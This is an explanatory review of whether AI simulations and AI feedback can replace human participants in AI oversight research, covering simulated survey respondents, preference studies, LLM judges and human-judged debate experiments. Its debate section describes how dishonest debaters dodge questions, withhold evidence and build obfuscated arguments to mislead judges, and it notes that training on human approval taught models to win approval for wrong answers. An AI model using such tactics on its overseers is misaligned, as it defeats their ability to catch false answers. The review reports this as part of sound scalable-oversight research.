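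A correlation does not measure scale, however. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4 made roughly this kind of error. Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the paper, puts the predicted effects at around twice their real size, and the German newspaper taz, in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, notes that human forecasters overestimate too. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

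Results from other collections of experiments are similar. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with 78% accuracy. Their predictions were least reliable for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Oversight researchers often need to know about interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, as when a warning helps novices but not experts.

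Simulation inflated the effects much more in the five experiments run by Park and colleagues. With demographic prompts, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times the human one, and with interviews and surveys it was still 4.9 times. The simulated and human effects correlated at 0.92, but five experiments are too few for that correlation to mean much.

Centaur, the best-known attempt at fine-tuning, is a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. A researcher who only wants predictions can accept this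 in familiar settings, but in unfamiliar ones a mechanism would be the main reason to expect the predictions to hold.

### Digital twins and the people they copy

The largest test of digital twins is much less encouraging. An earlier paper, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), had collected over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 Americans and reported that twins built from those answers reached 87% of the retest benchmark. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and asked each person's twin the same questions.

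They scored accuracy by the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, so a twin that says 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale gets 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers would have scored 0.629, the model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and the model with only fourteen demographic traits scored 0.746. Using hundreds of answers per person therefore improved accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographic traits alone.

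The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with those of the real people for each outcome, and the correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 with demographics alone. Correlation can rise without accuracy improving because the twins may rank people correctly and still miss their answers. If two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 put them in the right order, but each is off by one point, the same error as predicting 3 for both.

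A correlation of 0.20 is low for predicting which people an argument will fool. Averages over the whole sample were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that one would expect about the same error from asking ten people.

Peng and colleagues tested twins built on several models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.23, with the older GPT-4.1. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, possibly because Centaur uses an older base model or because the prompts did not suit it.

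The two studies differ partly in measurement and partly in subject matter. Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys that overlapped in theme with the questions they predicted, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new and varied tasks. In their revision, Park and colleagues also tested whether the simulations were individual. With demographic prompts, a simulated participant agreed with a generic one 75% of the time and with its own human source only 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with its source 73% of the time. Enough relevant information can evidently make a simulation resemble its source, but researchers have to know in advance what will be relevant.

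### Too little variety

Real people give a wider range of answers than simulated ones. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 94% of the outcomes. Pew Research Center simulated three of its own surveys with Claude Opus 4.6, using detailed profiles of respondents (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. Across almost 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by 12 points on average.

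Some of the errors were much larger. The simulation estimated that 98% of Americans believe China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, 56 points above the true figure (Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion*, 2026). It also put President Trump's approval at 46% when it was 34%, despite years of published polling.

Simulated survey answers can caricature groups. In Pew's simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 43%, and 86% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic thought billionaires were bad for the country, when the real figure was 45%. Angelina Wang, an AI researcher at Cornell, told Mother Jones in *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) that simulated members of marginalised groups resemble those groups as outsiders see them. This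 is a serious fault in a preference study, because researchers usually survey a group to learn how its members see things.

Changing the model can change the direction of the error. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 simulated a public with more extreme opinions than the real one, while Opus 4.6 simulated one that was too moderate. Newer models may do better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Opus 5.5, given a few examples, had an error of about 6 points on opinion surveys, meaning that about 6% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Pew's figure measures something slightly different, in another country, so comparing the two does not show how much of the improvement is due to the model. Much of the apparent skill at simulating a group is knowledge of the country as a whole. On another set of questions, the same paper's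 own simulator had an error of 4.5 points, and using the national figure for every group would have given an error of 5.6.

### Can past accuracy vouch for a new case?

All of these error rates come from questions that people had already answered, because measuring a simulation's error requires comparing its answers with real ones. But a researcher who already has the real answers has little need for simulated ones. A simulation is useful where its error is unknown, as when researchers study a new oversight method or a new AI model. If this argument is right, researchers cannot establish a simulation's accuracy in those cases without collecting answers from people.

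The argument, taken strictly, would also rule out weather forecasts. Nobody knows the error in tomorrow's forecast, but forecasters have checked the same method on thousands of earlier days, most of them similar to tomorrow. A record of past experiments can support the same kind of inference. Suppose a team plans a survey experiment in which Americans read a short text and report an attitude. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the model's predictions of hundreds of such effects, including some it could not have read about. The team can reasonably expect the predicted ranking of several texts to be roughly right and the real effects to be about half as large as predicted.

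How well this generalizes depends on how closely the new study resembles the old ones, and important differences can be hard to spot beforehand. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment and not at all in a new version. Both versions test the same bias, so a researcher who had validated the simulator on the first would have had good reason to trust it on the second. The twins probably reproduced the classic result because descriptions of it were in the training data.

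Researchers might instead check a simulator in the new setting by comparing its answers with those of people who have not received the treatment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this check on an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, and found that it mostly doesn't work. In all three models, the prompt that best reproduced the untreated group's answers was one that included examples from similar respondents. That prompt made the predicted treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in the predicted effect on pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

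A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out. If simulated answers are 10 points too high in both conditions, they look unrealistic but give the right effect. If they are 1 point too low without the treatment and 2 points too high with it, they look accurate, but the estimated effect is 3 points too high, an error that may be as large as the effect itself. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effect was only 0.10. The arithmetic applies to any model, but Li and Ji used small models that are now old, so the size of the errors may not carry over to newer ones.

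A simulator that agrees with itself may still not match people. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with three families of models. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own results but not equally good at reproducing people's, so they were reliable but not valid. Agreement between different models is better evidence, but models trained on similar text can share a mistake, just as human raters can. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted by taz, fears that simulated findings will feed into later synthetic data. If they do, agreement with the published literature will also be a weaker check.

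Experiments on oversight are harder to simulate than most because they depend on what people don't know. In Pew's surveys, 52% of Americans could say which right the First Amendment guarantees, while 98% of simulated respondents could. Peng and colleagues' twins also showed near-perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers. A study of whether a debate misleads its judge needs a judge who can be misled in the ways people are. Researchers can prompt a model to act ignorant, but to do so accurately, it would have to match which facts people don't know and what they believe instead.

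The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they were modelled on, and found online targeting less intrusive. A developer who used them to study how people feel about AI systems would get an answer that was too favourable.

A simulator that accurately predicts people's reactions to existing AI models may not predict their reactions to new ones. When Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, people began to approve wrong answers that they would previously have caught. A simulator validated on people's reactions to the models before this training could have missed the change. If developers trained a model against simulated judges, the training would reward any argument that worked on the simulation, including those that worked only because the simulation was wrong.

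### Piloting a study and settling its result

In a pilot, a simulator only needs to predict better than the researcher would without it. Suppose a team has ten versions of the instructions for human overseers and can test only three. If the predicted and true effects are normally distributed and correlate at r, picking the version with the highest prediction yields, on average, r times the gain from picking the version that is actually best. That is 85% of the possible gain when r is 0.85 and 20% when r is 0.20, and even 20% may be worth the cost of some prompts. However, the 0.85 figure comes from effects pooled across many different experiments, and ranking ten similar versions within one experiment is probably harder. Bickley notes that combining human and model forecasts in the *Nature* study was more accurate than using either alone, so the team should also make its own predictions.

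Simulated effects are a poor guide to how many people to recruit. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, where d is the effect in standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2, that is about 400 people per group. If a simulation doubled that effect, researchers relying on it would recruit only 100 per group, which would give them less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the true effect. With the 4.9-fold inflation that Park and colleagues found, the sample would be about 24 times too small.

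A researcher who uses simulations to settle whether a treatment works needs them to get the effect itself right, since no later study will catch the errors. In one experiment in the revision by Park and colleagues, the treatment had no significant effect in people (d = 0.04). Simulations with demographic prompts produced a significant positive effect, those based on surveys produced a significant negative one, and those based on interviews produced no significant effect. Someone with only the simulations could have reported any of the three results. Adding more simulated participants would not have helped, because even a systematic error becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample.

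A simulated result is enough for some decisions, such as dropping a confusing survey question, where a mistake would do little harm. For others, it depends on how wrong the simulator has been on similar human studies and whether an error of that size would change the decision. Simulation would rarely be enough to support a claim that a new oversight method keeps people from approving dangerous plans, because there are few similar studies and a mistake could do serious harm.

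Even a simulated pilot can do lasting harm if researchers never test the ideas that the simulator ranks low. Their human experiments will expose methods that the simulator overrated, but they will never discover the good ones it rejected. A team that tests three versions could choose two based on the simulator's predictions and one at random from the rest. The random choice lowers the expected gain, but it gives the team a human result on a version that the simulator would have discarded.

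## What do preference studies show that AI feedback does not?

Unlike a simulated participant, AI feedback usually doesn't imitate a particular person or group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one reply with the probability that a model does. People's preferences differ, so it matters which people the model is replacing, and preference studies are the main source of evidence on that.

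### How researchers run a preference study

Researchers have to decide whom to ask, what to show them, how participants should answer and how to combine the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for example, presents data from late 2023 on 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. The researchers matched their British and American samples roughly to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. All the participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole leaned white, Western and educated.

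Each participant had six conversations with AI models, two on any topic, two related to their values, and two on an issue that was controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings. Participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued with the model they had scored highest, and afterwards described what had been good or bad about the conversation.

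Letting people choose their topics makes the conversations realistic, but people who talk about different things see different replies, so their scores may differ because of the topic. Other studies give everyone prompts from a fixed set, which makes people easier to compare but leaves the researchers to decide which questions matter. Asking for reasons helps in both designs, because two people can pick the same reply for different reasons.

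To combine the answers, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of many reward models in RLHF. It gives each reply a score r, and the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

### What an average leaves out

In this model each reply has a single score for everyone, so differences between groups disappear. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One reply offers comfort from the user's faith and the other offers secular comfort. Suppose there are two groups of users with opposed majorities:

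| | Share of users | Prefer the secular reply | Prefer the religious reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 56% | 44% |

The overall figure is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24. The difference would be the same if both groups were split 56 to 44, and then treating the groups differently would gain nothing. Here, giving each group the reply that most of its members prefer would satisfy 80% of users instead of 56%, but nobody could learn this from the scores.

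The winner also depends on whom the researchers recruit. If Group 1 made up 40% of the sample instead of 60%, the religious reply would win with 56%, even though no one's preferences had changed. In the original sample, an LLM judge that always picked the secular reply would match the majority but go against what 44% of users want. A judge's agreement with majority votes is therefore weak evidence that it can represent a divided public.

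Kirk and colleagues used their own data to test the effect of recruitment. They let random samples of participants pick a favourite model and then measured how much other people liked that model. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse one. The population at large liked the models picked by samples of 100 white participants at least as much as those picked by representative samples of 100, but non-white people liked them less, which the average did not show. No single model would have pleased most people. The most popular model in the American sample was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time, even though it had at most three rivals in each conversation.

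*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study, found that age divides people's preferences between models more than ethnicity or politics does. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over. The disagreement had limits, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of ranking first overall.

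### Replies that nobody gets to choose

A study can only record preferences among the replies it offers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, investigated whether models offer enough variety. Through the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose among four replies to each. One was a model's default reply. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most prompts concerned two contrasts from research on global values: traditional versus secular values, and security ("survival") versus personal autonomy ("self-expression").

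The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts. The models' English replies were almost all secular and in favour of self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. GPT-4o classified 80–91% of the hand-labelled replies correctly, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain this lopsided result.

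Researchers usually build preference datasets by sampling a few replies from a model and asking people to choose among them. A set of four sampled replies included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Someone who wanted a traditional reply usually had to settle for whichever of the others they disliked least, and the dataset would record that choice as their preference.

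The researchers raised the figures to 60% and 53% by asking a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on such sets could also learn a chosen value. They beat their original versions in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, while models trained on ordinary samples stayed close to 50%. The same GPT-4o judge picked the preferred replies and scored the results, so it is still unclear whether people would notice as large a difference.

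Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences between topics. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

The models could already write the missing replies, but the developers lacked evidence that a large part of the public wanted them until the survey provided it. Neither hiring more raters to compare ordinary samples nor using a better LLM judge would have supplied those replies.

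### OpenAI's studies of public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

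*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, focused on people's reasons and published around 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 of these prompts. Participants rated criteria supplied by the researchers and could add their own. Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. A condensed version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

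Hitzig and colleagues then scored new replies against the criteria and had 982 people rank those replies. A given person preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Some of that gap reflects the agreement ceiling, since no single score can match people who disagree with one another. A developer who saw only the 75% figure could easily overestimate how well the criteria describe any one user.

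### Training on AI feedback

The best-known evidence in favour of AI feedback is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), in which Google researchers trained small models on three tasks, using either human preferences or those of a larger model, PaLM 2. Because the larger model tended to favour a reply for its position, they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then judged the trained models' outputs. The baseline was the same small model before training on preferences.

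| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply better than the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators liked the two kinds of model about equally in head-to-head comparisons on the first two tasks. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

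Paying people to label every training example is hard to justify for tasks like these. But human evaluators supplied all the figures in the table, and without them Lee and colleagues could not have shown that AI feedback was good enough. Because the figures are averages over evaluators, they don't show whether the two methods pleased different people.

Later studies have also had good results with AI feedback. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that image generators trained on AI preferences, with a statistical correction for the AI's errors, matched or beat ones trained entirely on human labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an LLM judging persuasive arguments on one topic agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time. In 84% of cases, it matched the other raters at least as well as an individual rater did.

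### Where LLM judges depart from people

AI feedback seems to match human preferences less well when the outputs are close in quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models trained to reason at length with stories by models without this training. Seven students of English and psychology judged 60 pairs and gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes, while a set of LLM judges favoured those models in 98.3% of the pairs.

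Some of this difference is expected, because a judge that could always detect a slight advantage would choose the slightly better model every time, even if people favored it only narrowly. But that can't explain the comparison between two DeepSeek models, where the reasoning model got only 42.9% of the student readers' votes and the judges still preferred it in 95% of pairs. Seven readers are too few to establish which model writes better, and none of their overall preferences differed significantly from an even split. They also agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance. The judges' near-unanimity is suspicious because the readers saw no such clear difference.

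The researchers had first checked their judges on an older collection of stories, where the judges' scores correlated at 0.64 with people's average ratings. But those stories differed more in quality, and a judge that can tell good stories from bad ones may be little help in choosing between two good ones. As models improve, more comparisons will be between good outputs, so developers have to repeat such checks on current outputs.

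LLM judges can also pick a winner when people disagree about which reply is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same replies. Their preferences conflicted on 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The most common cause was length, followed by causes such as format and ambiguous prompts. Errors in the replies contributed to only 14% and 24% of the conflicts, respectively. An LLM judge that could declare a tie still named a winner on 73.8% of the disputed pairs in the first dataset, almost the same as on pairs where people agreed (73.1%). In the second dataset, it named a winner slightly less often on disputed pairs than on pairs where people agreed.

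When people disagreed and one reply complied with a request that the other refused, the AI judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked the user what they meant. A model would therefore score lower if its developer made it ask, even for good reasons.

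Zhang, Wang and colleagues partly corrected this by training reward models on each annotator's label to predict a range of opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of these models scored about 0.62 and 0.65 at spotting divisive pairs, while ordinary reward models scored below 0.5. The improvement is modest, and it required data in which several people had judged the same pair.

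Predicting individuals is harder still. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 people playing interactive stories, usually with four options at each step. GPT-5, given a player's earlier choices, predicted the next one 34.2% of the time. Guessing the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time, and a standard recommendation method that learns from many players' choices reached 37.7%. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that players' histories contained little information about their personal taste, so GPT-5's result is only weak evidence that it is bad at inferring taste. Still, counting other people's choices predicted a player's next choice more accurately than GPT-5 did.

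Some differences between LLM judges and people arise because the judges have less information. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that LLM judges of long answers with references differ substantially from people, for instance in how they penalise citations that don't fit the text. Unlike people, the judges often can't open the cited sources. Giving them access to the documents may remove part of the difference without new human labels.

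### Which comparisons to send to people

If a model's labels are good enough for some comparisons but misleading for others, developers can split the labeling between people and the model. In 2024 Miranda and colleagues proposed a router that assigns each comparison to one or the other, choosing the mixture that should produce the best reward model.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) split the labelling between humans and LLMs. Human annotators carefully labelled a small set of comparisons. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves. LLMs labelled a larger set, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the LLMs' labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new comparisons resembling those it got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, they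 let the models sort through tens of millions more without human help. The largest of the resulting reward models outperformed all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. They also report that removing parts of the process confirmed the importance of the human labels.

The human labels in this scheme mostly help find the model's mistakes. Judging by the studies above, mistakes are likely to be common where users disagree about whether the model should refuse, where a request is ambiguous, where the content is political or sexual, and where two pieces of creative writing are about equally good. Human labels are least likely to change the outcome for tasks like summarising a post, where AI and human feedback produced equally popular models.

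### Are written principles enough?

A supporter of AI feedback can reply that people don't need to label anything if they have already written down what they want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation that the company revises in response to public feedback. People can debate a principle before adopting it, and a model can then apply it to millions of comparisons much more consistently than crowd workers could. Crowd workers also consider one prompt at a time, which makes some dangers hard to see. OpenAI's participants, for example, did not have to consider whether a permissive rule on political content would allow mass manipulation. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner, so votes on ordinary conversations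 may provide little information about safety.

This is a good argument against using crowd votes as the only guide to how a model should behave, but it doesn't show that a model applies the principles as people would. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could apply in very different ways. A model that misreads such a rule will do so consistently. *ABC-Align* (2026) points out that such errors persist however many AI labels a developer collects.

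The 80% agreement between the public and OpenAI's ranking model seems to support the principles, but OpenAI could only measure it by asking people. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. OpenAI also tried automating the revision of the Spec. In one conversation, a researcher inferred from the participants' comments that they would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI did not ask the participants about its final proposals, and it acknowledges that only asking them could establish whether it had understood them correctly.

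Survey answers could supply some of the missing evidence, though they need interpretation too. *PLURAL* (2026) used real answers to a values survey from 100 people in each of 20 countries. A model turned each person's answers into prompts with a preferred and a rejected reply, and researchers checked by hand that the results were faithful to the survey. But no respondent chose between the replies, so the comparisons record what the model inferred from the survey answers.

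Checking a set of principles takes far fewer people than labelling a training set. OpenAI found the topics on which its Spec and the public diverged with only about a thousand participants. The check doesn't stay valid indefinitely, because a different model may interpret the same text differently. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its result.

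## What have debates before human judges shown?

Preference ratings record which answers people like, but not whether they would notice a false one. Debate is meant to help them notice. But training AI systems to win debates rewards whatever persuades the judge, so it rewards honesty only if true arguments tend to persuade people more than false ones do. This is an empirical claim about people, which researchers have been testing since 2019.

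### What the theory leaves open

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited computing time can check an answer that comes with a short proof, and problems with such proofs form a class called NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class. For example, proving that White can force a win in a board game would require giving White's reply to every possible sequence of moves by Black, which may be too many to write down. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only looks at the final position.

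The result assumes that the debaters always find the best move and that the judge reads the final position correctly. Real debaters and judges can make mistakes. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that whether debate works in practice depends partly on empirical questions about humans.

### OpenAI's debates and the obfuscated-arguments problem

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people played every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on short but tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They chose this high target because they wanted honesty's advantage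 to be obvious without a large sample.

Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and kept returning to the strongest part of their case. The team therefore changed the rules so that each round focused on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then made ambiguous claims and decided later what they had meant. To stop this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent who doesn't know what has happened in the debate since making the claim. In debates between humans, a teammate can play the copy.

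In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that neither side knows where the mistake is. The debater chooses a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, then defends it with further claims of the same kind. The chance that ten independent claims like this are all true is about one in a thousand, so the honest debater knows that something is wrong but can't identify the mistake.

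For example, a debater could argue that a very large number is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. If the number is not prime, at least one claim is false, but an honest opponent may be unable to say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to distrust this trick, but their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

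If a dishonest argument has 200 steps and one error, a judge with time to check ten steps at random will find the error 5% of the time. Otherwise the argument will look just like a sound one. The honest debater can insist there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano's partly written examples already had about 30 claims each, and a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims should be only 74% sure that all of them are true (0.99³⁰).

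Theorists already knew that debate could fail when finding the best reply takes too much computation. The human debates showed that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on ordinary physics questions. A more careful judge would not solve the problem, because it is the debaters who lack the necessary knowledge. Barnes and Christiano therefore recommended pursuing possible solutions through theory and machine learning rather than more experiments on people.

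### From no gain to a ten-point gain

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer and to pick short passages that supported it. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the full story to choose between two answers. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the passages, and some also saw the passages and the arguments. Workers did worst with only the story and best with the passages but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

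One possible explanation was that the writers had not responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but the judges still did about equally well with and without them.

The first clear gain came from an experiment with stronger debaters and patient judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The participants took turns debating and judging. Judges could not read the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which software verified as genuine, and they decided when to end the debate. For comparison, they also judged consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

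Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Honest debaters could have done better, since they had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had kept key evidence from the judge, and there was no opponent to reveal it.

Michael and colleagues also scored how confident the judges were. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of p scored log₂(p), minus 0.05 for each extra round. Answering 50% at the start and stopping there scored −1, while a judge who was confidently wrong, giving the correct answer only 5%, scored about −4.3. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, so judges in consultancies did worse on average than if they had answered 50% at the start and stopped.

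Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was a poor liar. Judges were right more often with dishonest AI consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%). From these results alone, researchers could have concluded that debate doesn't help people, when the problem was that GPT-4 debated poorly.

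Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates out of AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters and consultants wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a language model picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained the human judges and selected them based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Language models also judged the same kinds of exchange.

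| Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over no help for both human and model judges. Its advantage over consultancy, in which a single adviser argues without an opponent, was 10 points for people and 22 for models. Testing only model judges would have given the correct ranking of the methods, but an estimate of how much an opponent helps people that was more than twice the actual figure.

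With model judges, Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive and fell when consultants were more persuasive. Letting human judges interrupt the debate with questions made no difference to their accuracy. The human judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were correct 94% of the time.

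### How much of the gain comes from a hidden text?

In both of these successful experiments, the judge couldn't read the story, so the debate supplied facts as well as arguments. Almost any honest source of facts would have helped. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the passages improved accuracy without any argument.

The opponent still seems to matter. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet the judges did better with debate. Consultancy lacked someone with a motive to quote the passages that the consultant would rather leave out. The benefit of having an opponent depends on the quotations being genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence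 and suggest that other fields would need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. They used language models in place of human judges, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text the judge could not see, and even there judges did better when they could read the text themselves. On the other questions, debate had little or no advantage when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters.

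Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided answer is a harder test and closer to what a developer needs to know. They also suspect that models have more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, which could make debate look worse than it would with human judges. They recommend studies with people to find out.

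A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reports that, without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, since a judge can learn little from debaters who know no more than the judge does.

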